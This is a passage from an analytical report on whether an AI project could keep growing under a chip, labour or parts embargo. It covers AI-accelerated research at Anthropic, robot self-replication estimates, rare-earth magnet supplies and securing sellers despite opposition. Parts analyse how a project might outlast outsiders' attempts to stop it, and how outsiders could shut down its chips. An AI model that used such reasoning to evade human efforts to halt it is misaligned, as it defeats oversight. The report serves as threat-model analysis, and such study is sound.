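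METR's study of Anthropic found the largest effect: the company's pace of progress had roughly doubled. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but if Tadepalli's argument about research compute is right, AI's share would be below half.

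Cotra uses the doubling to estimate how much researchers' labour has sped up. Software is only one source of progress, so it must have improved two to three times as fast as before. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, the speed-up in labour must be the square of that, or four to nine times. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times because ideas are becoming harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about 12 times. The agreement is encouraging, but people often misjudge how much a tool helps them.

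To make up for losing all growth in compute, a developer would need to speed up software progress about two- to threefold. Anthropic achieved this, but its compute was still growing, so the same researchers would probably have managed less under an embargo. METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding. Outsiders therefore can't check how much a shortage of chips would have slowed the company.

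METR's figures are the better guide to the prospects of a company under embargo, because the company keeps its human researchers, who can supply the judgement that the agents lack. The failures in Epoch AI's test matter more for AI systems acting without people, at least until newer models pass similar tests.

### What better software cannot replace

In the worked example, *K* stays constant, but real chips fail. Suppose a fifth of them fail every year and the project can't replace any. At r = 1.2, starting at the same speed as before, ten doublings of software would take 5.6 years instead of 2.9. At r = 0.7, the project would never complete them, because its software would level off at just under 100 times its original productivity. Its effective compute would then shrink along with its chips.

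The software route therefore works best for a project with a large stock of fairly new chips and a goal it can reach within a few years. Such a project might become much more capable even under a complete chip embargo. It might also find ways to run its chips more gently, or design a replacement for a broken cooling pump. But someone would still have to make the pump, and a new processor design is useless without a factory to produce it. Software progress alone does not get a project past the growth threshold, and it helps with survival only by making the remaining machines more useful.

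Software progress also gives limited help with defence. Better AI could find and repair weaknesses in the project's computer systems, but it could not keep a data centre running after an attacker destroyed its electrical transformers.

To slow the research itself, outsiders would have to shut down chips that are already running. In the model above, shutting down half the chips would make software progress about 2.3 times slower at r = 1.2, and 1.6 times slower at r = 0.7.

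## Whether robots can replace the human workforce, and how fast

However good its software becomes, an AI project still depends on physical work such as mining copper, mounting transformers and making cooling pumps. If robots could do this work and also build more robots, the project's machines could multiply without human workers. In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) use the title phrase to mean accelerating physical growth driven by robots and factories that build more robots and factories.

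A Forethought research note predicts that the shift to robot labor will start later than a software intelligence explosion and move more slowly. A developer can run millions of copies of an AI system as soon as it has trained one, but would need years to build millions of robots. Training data is also scarcer for physical work than for office work.

### From directed workers to robot factories

In the first of the note's three stages, AI systems watch human workers through cameras, direct them in real time and coordinate whole factories. The best manual workers produce up to twice as much as the average worker in the same firm, and top firms about three times as much as the average firm. Output could double again as office workers move to manual jobs once AI does their old ones. Together, these gains would multiply output by 12, which Davidson and Hadshar round down to about ten.

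A project under a supply cutoff would probably gain less. It may have few office workers to move, and without them the same figures give only a sixfold gain. A smelter already running at full capacity also can't produce six times as much metal just because its workers are better directed. But this stage needs only AI, cameras and earpieces, so it could come early. Lee thinks AI systems could run a whole society through people with earpieces a decade or more before robots could do everything affordably, though he hopes people would refuse.

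In the second stage, robots replace the workers. A group of factories full of different machines can copy itself as a whole, so no individual robot has to. Many early robots may be human-shaped, since most existing equipment is built for human bodies.

In the third stage, very small machines build things almost atom by atom. Davidson and MacAskill's *When will AI transform the physical world?* calls this stage atomically precise manufacturing. Small things copy themselves faster than large ones. Some bacteria double in hours, and fruit flies in days. Cotra thinks superintelligent systems might skip ordinary robots and go straight to tiny, partly biological machines, whereas Lee suspects such technology would take decades to develop.

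Nobody can usefully estimate when the third stage will happen or how fast it will go. Davidson and Hadshar tried to estimate how quickly the number of robots might double by the time the Earth could hold no more of them. They extrapolated from the rate at which other products became cheaper as output grew. Their cautious version gives a doubling time of a few days and their aggressive version gives less than a second, which suggests that the method doesn't work when extended that far.

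### Two estimates of about one year

The note's estimates for the second stage have a firmer basis. They assume today's physical technology and plentiful AI systems to control it.

By one estimate, factories could produce their own value in new equipment in about 2.1 years. In 2022, American manufacturing produced $2.6 trillion of value with $5.4 trillion of physical capital. If all of that output were new capital, the stock would double in 5.4 ÷ 2.6 years.

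The other estimates how soon a humanoid robot could pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works day and night, and does each job twice as well as the average worker, could do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year. If the robot costs $100,000 to make, it pays for itself in five months.

| Estimate | Before corrections | Corrections that lengthen it | Corrections that shorten it | Result |
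|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory output | 2.1 years | Complex factories take more than a year to build; human labour adds to costs | Factories can run all night; better management by AI cuts the time by a factor of 2 to 4 | 1 year or less |
| Robot payback | 5 months | The robots need new factories, and building them fast costs more | AI replaces paid engineers and managers, perhaps half the cost of a robot | About 1 year or less |

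The need for new factories greatly lengthens the second estimate. A robot's price includes a small charge for the factory that made it, because the owner might spread the factory's cost over ten years. If the number of robots is to double in one year, the owner has to recover that cost in one year, so the charge rises tenfold. Davidson and Hadshar therefore lengthen the five months to between one and two years before allowing for cheaper engineering. They trust this estimate less than the first. They mostly give one year as their answer, although one passage says "a few years".

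*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) also arrives at six months, using a similar payback calculation. It adds that robots could multiply even faster than they pay for themselves, because investors would rush to fund such a profitable business. This holds only while suppliers are willing to sell. Under an embargo, a robot may still do $240,000 worth of work a year, but its owner can't buy motors if nobody will deliver them.

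Both of Forethought's estimates are weakened by measuring everything in dollars. American manufacturing output includes food and medicine, which can't become factory equipment, and the $5.4 trillion figure leaves out the mines and power stations that factories depend on. Neither subtracts machines that wear out. A better calculation would track what each industry needs from the others.

### Binder's calculation for a whole economy

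Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, published such a calculation in August. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) uses the US government's 2017 input-output tables, which cover 402 industries.

The International Input-Output Association's *Archives Exhibition Guide* explains that each industry's row in these tables shows what it sells, and its column shows what it buys. Dividing a purchase by the buyer's total output gives a coefficient, such as the cents' worth of steel in a dollar's worth of cars. Companion tables list each industry's buildings and equipment. In 1945 the method's inventor, Wassily Leontief, used it to project America's steel needs for 1950 to within a couple of percentage points.

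John von Neumann showed how to find the fastest growth of an economy that makes all its own inputs. Call the output of the industries *x*, a list with one number for each. If people consume nothing and there is no trade, that output has only three uses:

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here *A* gives the materials used up per dollar of output, *D* the replacements for worn-out capital, and *B* the capital each industry needs. The last term is the new capital required for every industry to grow at rate *g*. Von Neumann's method finds the mix of industries that gives the largest *g* without any industry running short.

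An invented economy with two industries shows how this works.

| Industry | Output a year | Materials used a year | Machines it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Materials | $100 | $20 | $100 |
| Machines | $160 | $80 | $80 |

The two industries use exactly the $100 of materials that the first one makes. Together they need $180 of machines. If a tenth of these wear out each year, replacing them takes $18 of the $160 of new machines, leaving $142 for expansion. The economy can therefore grow at 142 ÷ 180, or 79% a year. With continuous compounding, it doubles in about ten and a half months. With a larger share of machine-making, the economy would run short of materials, and with a smaller share it would have materials it couldn't use.

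Binder's result for the American economy is similar. His technical series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, uses 398 of the industries and adds the obstacles one at a time. The figures below assume that factories run around the clock, with realistic stops for maintenance.

| Assumption added | Growth rate a year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Labour costs nothing | 0.85 | 0.8 years |
| Robots and computers replace workers, at a cost | 0.79 | 0.9 years |
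| Mining and energy become more expensive | 0.70 | 1.0 years |
| New equipment takes 1 month to start work, and new buildings 6 months | 0.59 | 1.2 years |
| People consume part of the output | 0.32 | 2.2 years |

If new buildings took two years to become useful and equipment half a year, the growth rate before the extra mining and energy costs would be 0.46, and the economy would still double in about a year and a half. The cost of robots has little effect on the result. Binder assumes a robot costs $30,000, but if robots cost ten times as much and the AI systems needed ten times the computing, an economy working today's hours would still double in just over two years.

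Binder calculates that the economy would double every 20 months if robots removed the shortage of workers and owners reinvested half of the output. Today's economy grows far more slowly because people consume about four-fifths of what it produces, and extra factories would have no workers to staff them. Binder assumes no new technology apart from the AI and robots, so better production methods could make growth even faster.

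The calculation is good evidence that buildings, metals and machine tools would not by themselves limit a fully automated economy to today's growth rates. Binder assumes full automation from the start, so the calculation doesn't show that it is possible.

### What changes when a project owns only part of an economy

In the invented economy, a project might own the machine plants but buy its materials from outsiders. If they stop selling to it, it can make no machines once its stores run out. Its growth rate then falls from 79% a year to minus 10%, the rate at which its machines wear out, rather than to a share of the 79% in proportion to what it owns.

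A company that made its own robots and ran its own data centres would own very little of the industry it needed. In Binder's fastest-growing economy, robot manufacturing accounts for 1.4% of output and data centres for 0.5%, compared with 19.5% for construction, 17.1% for machinery and 6.7% for primary metals.

A state programme in a large industrial country comes much closer to the closed economy that the model requires, but even a whole country isn't fully closed. Binder assumes no trade, so his calculation treats every machine that America now imports as one that American factories could make at the industry's average cost. An EUV machine from ASML, for example, would be counted in a broad category of machinery. When a reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* suggested that chipmaking might be the bottleneck, Binder was sceptical, because chips are a small part of the capital that growth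 requires. But he accepted that such a bottleneck could be hidden inside a larger sector.

Binder found comparable growth rates for most of the 18 industrial countries he checked, which shows that they use similar methods of production. They may still depend on each other, since a small country that imports all its machine tools can have a high growth rate in this model.

Even a country with every industry would need time to change each one's share of output. Machinery would have to grow from about 1% of output to 17%. In the second part of the series, *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that energy production would take about four years to double and then about two years to double again. Energy production would grow more slowly than the number of robots because the energy industry is already large and needs a lot of capital, whereas robots could go from near zero to tens of millions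 within a few years.

The second part also models an automated sector that starts from nothing, reinvests everything it makes and receives a steady flow of goods from the ordinary economy. If that flow is 13% of national output, the sector grows as large as the rest of the economy in about five years. At 0.1%, it takes about twelve years. To test a cutoff in this model, we set the growth rate to 0.6 and capital to three dollars for each dollar of annual output, which roughly reproduces both results. Stopping the flow after one year then delays the sector's growth to that size by only a little over a year in either case.

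Once an automated sector can make everything it needs, cutting off its supplies achieves little. Outsiders therefore need to watch which inputs the sector still cannot make, more than its size or growth rate.

### How many robots factories make now

All these figures describe growth after robots can do the work. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study for Epoch AI, covers the earlier period, when people still build the robots.

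| Type | Made in 2025 | Recent doubling time of annual output |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | about 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | about 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | about 570,000 | 8 years |
| Wheeled robots | about 33 million | 3.5 years |
| Drones | about 16 million | 2.7 years |

The average doubling time, counting each type of robot equally, is about three years. Excluding robotic arms, a mature product with slow growth, lowers it to just under two. Most of the wheeled robots are vacuum cleaners, which are not expected to replace workers in industries such as copper mining. The six-month doubling time for humanoids isn't a reliable trend either, because output started from a tiny base and most buyers want the robots for research or marketing.

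If robots suddenly became useful enough to replace manual workers, demand would soar. Denain and Rivière compare this with wartime production. American output of fighter planes, for example, was growing 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War raised demand, and 2.8-fold a year once it had. In the most comparable cases, the yearly growth multiple rose by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2. A similar change would cut the doubling time for robot arms, wheeled robots and drones to between 10 and 16 months.

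The need to build new factories would delay the increase in robot production. A factory takes six to nine months to build in China when cost is not a constraint and two years or more in most Western countries, though converting an American car plant can take as little as six months. Making 10 million humanoids a year would require about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas. Building them would take 40,000 people and running them another 40,000 to 120,000, so a project would depend on many human workers before robots could replace them.

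Parts set another limit. Dividing the world's yearly output of each part by the number in one humanoid gives the most humanoids that existing suppliers could support:

| Part | Most humanoids a year |
|---|---|
| Planetary reducers | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal reducers | 500,000 |
| Strain wave reducers | 1 million |
| Torque sensors | 1.25 million |
| Planetary roller screws | 1.5 million |
| Servo motors | 4.5 million |

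Reducers are gears that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into the slow, strong movement of a joint. The lowest ceiling is about 30 times the number of humanoids made in 2025, but it assumes that robot makers get every reducer in the world. Denain and Rivière expect suppliers to expand. If demand jumped at the end of 2027, they think factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million.

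The study leaves out robots that help build robots, which would speed up production after the first few waves. Its three-year average therefore describes growth before robots take over their own manufacture, while Forethought's one year describes growth afterward, so the two estimates don't conflict.

### From one million robots to 100 million

Going from one million robots to 100 million takes about 6.6 doublings, since 2 to the power of 6.6 is about 100. How long that takes depends almost entirely on the time per doubling.

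| Doubling time | Time from 1 million to 100 million |
|---|---|
| 6 months | 3.3 years |
| 1 year | 6.6 years |
| 2 years | 13 years |
| 3 years | 20 years |

Outsiders who expect the number of robots to double every three years would think they had two decades to act, but they might have only seven years. If the robots have to be humanoids, the first million is still some way off, since building that many would take more than 60 years at the 2025 rate.

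Growth could speed up. Davidson and Hadshar expect the growth rate to double after every one to five doublings in the number of robots, because robots get cheaper as factories make more of them. If the first doubling takes a year and the growth rate doubles after every three doublings, reaching 100 million robots takes 4.7 years, instead of 6.6 at a constant growth rate.

Wear slows the growth of the robot stock. Suppose factories make enough robots to double the stock in a year if none fail. If a fifth fail each year, doubling takes 1.4 years and reaching 100 million robots takes more than nine. If half fail each year, reaching 100 million takes about 24 years. How long robots last therefore matters as much as how fast factories can make them.

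### Hands and repairs

Wear is one of Lee's main reasons for doubting that robots will soon replace people. In his conversation with Cotra, he contrasts the human body, which can work for decades, with a prototype robot that costs perhaps a million dollars, runs for an hour or two on its battery and needs repair after a few days. A robot that did $240,000 of work a year would earn about $4,600 a week. If it broke down every week and each repair cost more than that, it would lose money even if the robot itself were free.

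Lee also thinks the hands of today's robots lack the touch sensors and fine control needed to pick up a fragile object without crushing it, even though robots can dance. Cotra suspects that humanoid robots are not very useful mainly because the AI controlling them is poor. If she is right, better AI could make existing robots much more useful, as a software update can improve a car.

Binder's evidence supports Cotra here. People have used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and amputees farm and weld with a simple split hook that has no sense of touch. Crude hands can evidently do a great deal under intelligent control. These examples are weaker evidence about cost, because remote control was worth paying for only where a person couldn't be present. Lee himself grants that cheap, reliable robots with bad hands could do most tasks if people redesigned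 other machines to suit them, perhaps with bigger knobs. Better hands would also need more parts. Tesla's Optimus has about 50 actuators in each hand, and Denain and Rivière estimate that such designs could at least triple the number of reducers per robot.

Lee also cites Starship's delivery robots, which carry lunches along pavements. They seemed to work well when he saw them at a university, and he expected them to spread everywhere. Six years later the company had grown a lot, but its robots were still uncommon. Lee blames some mixture of engineering, maintenance and thin profits. Cotra asked whether he would extrapolate the trend if production of good robots began to double every year. Lee agreed that manufacturing costs would then be predictable, but not that repairs would become cheap on the same schedule.

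Lee expects 10 to 20 years to pass between the first robot with all the necessary human abilities and 100 million or a billion affordable ones. Going from 1,000 robots to 100 million takes 16.6 doublings, so even his forecast requires the number of robots to double every 7 to 14 months, which is close to Forethought's estimate. Lee's timeline is longer mostly because he believes a good enough robot doesn't exist yet.

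### The last 1% of tasks

Even a good robot may not be able to do a whole job. For most tasks, Lee expects a cheap specialised machine to do 95% to 99% of the work while a person carries parts to it, unloads it or repairs it. Replacing that person might require an expensive humanoid, so a company would keep the person and buy more of the cheap machines. Waymo had a similar problem with driverless cars. Lee recalls that its software already handled 99% of cases ten years earlier, but nobody could predict how long the remaining errors would take to fix.

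Cotra expects AI systems that learn from a very broad range of physical tasks to learn the unusual ones along with the common ones, much as language models learned coding and essay writing at about the same time. She would change her mind if robots stopped making progress in the next few years. Lee would change his mind if factories started producing large numbers of cheap, durable humanoids.

*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) analyses the last few tasks mathematically. It defines a task as a bottleneck if output can't grow without limit unless people or machines do ever more of the task, or each additional unit of it becomes ever more valuable. Human labour remains necessary if automating a bottleneck would take more computing than the economy has, or if no amount of computing would be enough. But the paper assumes that some physical tasks are bottlenecks, so it doesn't show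 whether any of Lee's examples will remain a bottleneck.

Binder argues that a few such tasks would not prevent an industrial explosion. If people still had to do one task in 20, workers whose jobs had been automated could move to the remaining tasks. Production could then grow twentyfold before the economy ran short of workers. If people had to do only one task in 100, it could grow a hundredfold. If production doubled every year, twentyfold growth would take a little over four years, and Binder expects AI systems to have automated the remaining tasks by then.

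The argument is strong for a large country, which has the workers and can retrain them, though some would have to move and some jobs require unwritten skills that take years to learn. It doesn't apply to a project that has lost its outside workers. For example, a project might need a million people to run its operations, including its supply chain, without robots, but be able to keep only 20,000 after a cutoff. If people must still do one task in 20, the project needs 50,000 workers, so its staff can run only two-fifths of the operation, and less if they lack the right skills or are in the wrong places. If robots can do all but one task in 100, it needs only 10,000 workers and has more than enough.

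## What robot factories would still have to buy: chips, magnets and precision parts

Robots that replaced a project's workers would contain parts from many suppliers. A humanoid has a main processor, many smaller chips that control its motors, cameras and other sensors, a battery, and usually 20 to 40 precision gears in its joints. An industrial arm, such as those that weld car bodies, typically has six joints and plugs into the mains, so it needs fewer gears and no battery, but its motors and their magnets are much bigger. *March Pr-Nd Drop Likely Due to Weak Demand Outlook*, from the metals-data company SMM, estimates that the average industrial robot contains 20 kilograms of magnets. Alden's *the robot boom has a magnet problem* puts the figure for a humanoid at 2 to 4.5 kilograms.

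| Part | World output a year | Main producers |
|---|---|---|
| Main processors | – | Taiwan, mainly TSMC |
| Cameras and tiny motion sensors | 7 billion and 31 billion | Many countries |
| Batteries | 2 billion kilowatt-hours | China, by a wide margin |
| Precision gears | About 17 million of the three main types | Established Japanese firms and fast-growing Chinese ones |
| Rare-earth magnets | Roughly 315,000 tonnes | China, with 94% of the high-performance kind; Japan, with about 5% |

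Sensors and batteries are unlikely to delay production. If each humanoid carried a 2-kilowatt-hour battery, ten million humanoids would use 1% of the world's yearly battery output. Most of a robot's chips are also simple enough for many countries to make.

Gears are scarcer, and they set Epoch AI's ceiling of roughly 500,000 humanoids a year. But Denain and Rivière point out that gear makers work to tolerances of micrometres, not nanometres, and need no clean rooms. They think gear output could plausibly rise 10- to 30-fold if demand soared. Alden, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, doesn't think gears hold back Western robot makers at all.

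Magnets are a bigger problem, because China makes nearly all of them. The strongest magnets combine iron and boron with two "light" rare earths, neodymium and praseodymium. A small amount of dysprosium or terbium, both "heavy" rare earths, keeps them from weakening in a hot motor. According to the International Energy Agency's *Rare Earth Elements*, China mined 60% of the world's magnet rare earths in 2024, refined 91% and made 94% of sintered magnets, the high-performance kind. China produces over 99% of refined dysprosium and terbium, according to Adamas Intelligence's *Rare Earth Magnet Market Outlook to 2040* (2026).

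### What China has restricted since 2025

| Announced | What the controls cover | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Technology for processing rare earths and making magnets | In force |
| 2024 | Gallium, germanium and antimony for the United States | Suspended until 27 January 2027, except for military users |
| April 2025 | Seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, and magnets that contain them | In force; exporters need licences |
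| October 2025 | Five more rare earths, processing equipment, and foreign goods with Chinese rare earths in them | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

The April 2025 controls quickly reduced Chinese magnet exports, which fell to 1,239 tonnes in May and recovered to 5,952 tonnes by December, according to S&P Global. The IEA reports that some carmakers in the United States, Europe and elsewhere ran their factories below capacity or shut them temporarily. These carmakers' *b* for magnets, as defined earlier, was a matter of weeks. Because China then granted licences, we can't tell from this episode how long they would have needed to find a substitute.

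In April 2025, Musk told investors that the magnet shortage caused by the controls had also affected production of Tesla's humanoid robot, Optimus. He said China wanted an assurance that the magnets were not for military use. Tesla was not yet selling the robot, so it's hard to say how much output Tesla lost.

Export licensing gives China finer control than a general ban would. Adamas Intelligence's *Rare Earth Market Monthly October 2025* (2025) reports that European companies complained in September 2025 that officials were granting licences selectively. In January 2026 China tightened its controls on goods with possible military uses, but only for exports to Japan. Japan's imports of dysprosium raw material fell 82% in the first half of the year, according to a headline accompanying *China ready to continue facilitating review, approval of rare-earth export licenses* (2026) in the Chinese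 state newspaper Global Times. The article also quotes a ministry spokesperson who offered to keep approving licences for Europe and hoped for concessions on Chinese companies' licence applications in return.

Companies trying to replace Chinese magnets have had more trouble than companies that just want to buy them. S&P Global found that exports of some heavy rare-earth oxides and alloys, the ingredients for magnets, had not recovered as fast as exports of finished magnets. BOFIT (2026), a research institute at the Bank of Finland, reports that in June 2026 China also put ten American companies on its export control list, including MP Materials, which runs the only rare-earth mine in the United States, and the processor USA Rare Earth.

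The October 2025 controls would have gone much further, because they also covered products that other countries make with Chinese rare earths. The IEA estimates that $6.5 trillion of yearly production outside China would be at risk if China enforced the controls in full and refused licences. That figure includes the full value of each car or server that contains a magnet worth a few dollars, so it measures how much production depends on magnets, not how much companies would lose after redesigning their products.

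China suspended these controls for a year after a summit with the United States. On 9 November 2026 it extended the suspension by only two months, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The newsletter Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) notes that the April 2025 licences were never part of the truce. The suspension for gallium and germanium, which chipmakers use, is just as short, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

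### Magnets for ten million humanoids

Alden cites a Bank of America Institute projection that factories will make ten million humanoids a year by 2035. (Goldman Sachs's central estimate is 1.4 million.) With 2 to 4.5 kilograms of magnets in each, ten million humanoids would need 20,000 to 45,000 tonnes a year.

Estimates of world output of neodymium-iron-boron (NdFeB) magnets vary. MarketPublishers' *Global Nd-Fe-B Magnet Supply, Demand and Key Producers, 2026-2032*, a commercial market report, puts 2025 sales at 315,000 tonnes. Adamas Intelligence's *Humanoid robots and the future of motors and NdFeB markets* calculates that ten billion humanoids would use 186 times the world's annual output. That implies an annual output of about 215,000 tonnes if each robot contains about 4 kilograms of magnets, the amount Adamas Intelligence assumes elsewhere for advanced robots.

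According to the IEA, demand outside China is about 40,000 tonnes of magnet rare earths a year, and plants there can meet 14% of it, or 5,600 tonnes. In the IEA's projections, 57,000 tonnes of magnets contain 18,000 tonnes of these rare earths, so we estimate that 5,600 tonnes is enough for about 18,000 tonnes of magnets.

| Supply | Tonnes of magnets a year | Share that ten million humanoids would need |
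|---|---|---|
| World output | 215,000 to 315,000 | 6% to 21% |
| Output outside China | About 18,000 | 110% to 250% |
| Expected output outside China in 2035, if announced projects succeed | 57,000 | 35% to 79% |

A robot industry that can buy Chinese magnets could therefore build ten million humanoids a year without using most of the world's supply. If it couldn't buy them, it would need more magnets than all the plants outside China now make, and carmakers, wind turbine makers and armed forces want those magnets too.

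Alden estimates that ten million humanoids would need about 12% of the world's dysprosium and terbium, the heavy rare earths used in magnets. This figure depends on how hot the motors run, and could rise or fall by up to half if robot makers used magnets one grade more or less heat-resistant. The robots would also need about 9,000 tonnes of the light rare earths neodymium and praseodymium, a tenth of world sales in 2024. Refineries outside China already produce 7,800 tonnes of these, and China doesn't restrict exports of them in refined form. Robots need relatively less heavy rare earth than electric cars do, because car motors run hotter. That helps Western robot makers a little, but Alden expects that either group could still limit them.

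### From workers to parts

These figures support the objection that robots may only shift a project's dependence on outsiders from workers to parts. The new dependence could even be worse. Tens of millions of workers in dozens of countries now keep AI systems running, and no single government could order them all to stop, whereas a single Chinese ministry could withhold nearly all the high-performance magnets on the world market. Alden concludes that if China tightened its controls, robot production elsewhere could grow only as fast as mining and processing outside China.

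The objection is strong for growth but much weaker for survival. A strike or recall of human workers stops their labour the same day, but a finished robot already has its magnets and keeps working when deliveries stop. Its magnets may also outlast the rest of it, so a workshop could move them from a broken robot to a new one. Batteries and gears wear out and are harder to reuse. If a project had a million robots and a fifth of them failed every year, it might need 200,000 new sets of gears a year but few new magnets.

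Robots therefore replace a continuing supply of labour with a stock of machines that the project already has. If a cutoff came when a project had a million robots, it would lose little at first, whereas one that relied on a million foreign workers might stop at once.

### Substitutes and what they cost

A robot maker could avoid rare earths by using ferrite magnets, which are mostly iron oxide. The IEA says they have about a tenth of the magnetic strength of rare-earth magnets. Designers can partly compensate for this, and Alden estimates that a ferrite motor has to be only about 30% heavier to produce the same turning force. The extra weight is probably acceptable in most joints, but a hand has little room for larger motors. Since hands contain only a modest share of a robot's magnets, a maker could save its rare-earth magnets for them and use ferrite in the legs and arms.

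Some motors use an electric current instead of permanent magnets to create their magnetic field. They suit cars, whose motors turn continuously, better than robots, which often have to hold a limb still. Holding it still would use current constantly, which would heat the joint and drain the battery. These motors also need more copper, according to Adamas Intelligence. But if carmakers adopted them, robot makers could use the magnets that cars no longer needed.

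A robot with stronger gearing can also use smaller magnets. Western humanoids tend to use this design, which is why they are near the 2-kilogram end of Alden's range, while Chinese makers save money on gears by using larger magnets. The Western design needs more of the precision gears that Denain and Rivière consider the tightest part of the supply chain.

Magnet makers can instead use less of the heavy rare earths. Grain-boundary diffusion, a coating process, often cuts the dysprosium by half or more, but China restricts exports of the equipment. The IEA found only one supplier elsewhere, whose equipment costs around 12 times as much. After April 2025 some magnet makers began to replace dysprosium and terbium with holmium, which was still unrestricted, but China put holmium on its October list. A substitute gives little protection if the same supplier can restrict it too.

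Iron nitride magnets contain no rare earths and might one day be nearly as strong as today's best magnets. The American company Niron Magnetics has started building a factory for them in Minnesota. But nobody has yet shown that they last or withstand heat, so a project can't rely on them for a robot it wants to build soon.

A project could use older chips as its robots' processors, but they would use more electricity. Suppose a robot draws 500 watts, 50 of them for its processor, and an older chip needs four times as much power for the same work. The robot then draws 650 watts, and a battery that lasted two hours lasts about an hour and a half. The project could also run the robot's AI in a data centre, but that would use up installed compute, and the robot would stop working whenever it lost its connection.

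Recycling currently helps China most, because about three-quarters of recycled magnet material is scrap from magnet factories. Argus Media's *China's recycled rare earth output falls in 2024* counts about 40 plants in China that together can recover more than 80,000 tonnes of rare-earth oxide a year from scrap. In the rest of the world, the largest untapped source is old electronics. The IEA estimates that electronic waste contains around 50,000 tonnes of rare earths. By Alden's figures, a humanoid needs 0.6 to 1.4 kilograms, so even a tenth of that would be enough for roughly 4 to 8 million humanoids. Companies recover very little of it today because the magnets are tiny and someone has to take each device apart. An embargoed project might accept that expense, especially if robots did the work.

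New mines and refineries would be the most complete solution, but they take the longest. The IEA reports that new mining projects take about eight years on average. Separating heavy rare earths can take up to 40 times as many steps as separating light ones. Equipment for the later stages of magnet making can cost 5 to 12 times as much from outside China as from within it, and often takes two to three times as long to arrive.

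Governments have nevertheless started to pay for a lot of construction. Adamas Intelligence counted nearly 80,000 tonnes of yearly magnet capacity outside China, operating or planned for 2030, more than the 57,000 tonnes of output the IEA expects in 2035. The IEA's lower figure is safer for planning, because companies often build late or run new plants below capacity.

The price of the material itself is not a serious obstacle. Rare earths make up less than 1% of a vehicle's value, according to the IEA's *Supply concentration, export restrictions and declining investment*. At about $44 a kilogram, the average price in MarketPublishers' report, a humanoid's magnets cost between $90 and $200. Even at ten times that price, they would add less than $2,000 to a robot that might cost $100,000.

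Stockpiling is therefore cheap for a project that acts early. Magnets for ten million humanoids would cost between $0.9 billion and $2 billion, less than SpaceX has committed to gas turbines. But the order would equal between a third and four-fifths of China's 2025 magnet exports, which totalled 57,000 tonnes. China would notice and could refuse the export licences.

### What a project needs once, and what it needs for every robot

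| Input | How the need grows |
|---|---|
| Magnets, gears, motors, chips, sensors and batteries | With every robot, and again for repairs |
| Factory buildings, gear-cutting machines, magnet presses and furnaces | With yearly output; a second line needs a second set |
| Designs, process knowledge and control software | Hardly at all, once the project has them |

A project that grows from one million humanoids to 100 million needs another 99 million sets of parts. Their magnets would weigh about 200,000 to 450,000 tonnes, or 11 to 25 years of present output outside China. A fast-growing project would soon use up any stockpile, but a magnet press or a gear-cutting machine can make parts for years. A project that plans to grow and has limited time before a cutoff should therefore spend at least some of its money on machines for making parts and on people who know how to run them. The machines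 are useful only if the project also has a source of rare-earth metal and steel.

### Starting after the cutoff

A project that waits until a cutoff to start building robots has no stock of parts or robots. How much that matters depends on who is withholding supplies.

If China alone stopped selling magnets to an American company, the company could probably still get enough for 500,000 humanoids a year by outbidding carmakers. It would need 1,000 to 2,250 tonnes a year, or 6% to 13% of output outside China, and it could use ferrite magnets in the larger joints. For the first few hundred thousand robots, the supply of gears and the two years or more that a new Western factory takes would limit production more than magnets would. Losing Chinese magnets would seriously constrain the company only if it wanted to make millions of robots a year.

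By contrast, a Chinese state programme under a Western embargo would have magnets, batteries and a growing gear industry at home, and would mainly lack the best processors. The embargo would hold back the programme's data centres but might do little to stop it from building robots, since a robot can work with an older chip.

If every outside supplier joined the cutoff, a company starting from nothing would be much worse off. It could salvage magnets and motors from cars and appliances, but it would have to find rare-earth ore and learn to make precision gears, and a new mine alone might take eight years. This work would also require many people, and the cutoff might already have taken away much of the company's workforce. Robots can help build the factories that make robot parts, but only if the project has enough robots before it loses its workers.

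## Securing supplies through money, persuasion and political influence

A project does not have to make its own chips or magnets if it can always buy them. It crosses the *influence threshold* when it can count on a seller for every input it needs, even while others want the project stopped. It depends on outsiders as much as before, but nobody who controls its supplies will refuse it.

Even if a seller is willing, someone else may be able to block the sale. ASML may want to sell an EUV machine, but it needs an export licence and the cooperation of a bank and a carrier. For each input, an assessor should therefore list everyone who could stop the delivery. A reliable seller can also turn hostile suddenly after an election or the appointment of a new chief executive.

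Suppose a project needs 20 inputs, and each seller has a 20% chance of giving in to pressure and refusing to sell. If the sellers decide independently, the project's chance of getting all 20 inputs depends heavily on how many sellers each input has.

| Sellers of each input | Chance that the project can buy all 20 |
|---|---|
| One | 1% |
| Two | 44% |
| Three | 85% |
| Three, but only one for a single input | 69% |

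If one of the 20 inputs has only one seller, the risk of a shortage rises from 15% to 31%. Real sellers rarely decide independently, though. Three companies under one government count as a single seller if that government can order them all to stop selling.

### A reluctant ASML

Tom Davidson and Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, used ASML as a test case in an online discussion of Davidson's essay about one country outgrowing the world. They imagined a company that has superintelligent AI and is some months ahead of its nearest rival.

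Davidson argued that the company would grow fastest by using the machines, skills and knowledge of existing firms, which might demand a large share of the profits in return. ASML could hold out because it has a strong monopoly and could wait six months to make a deal with the rival instead.

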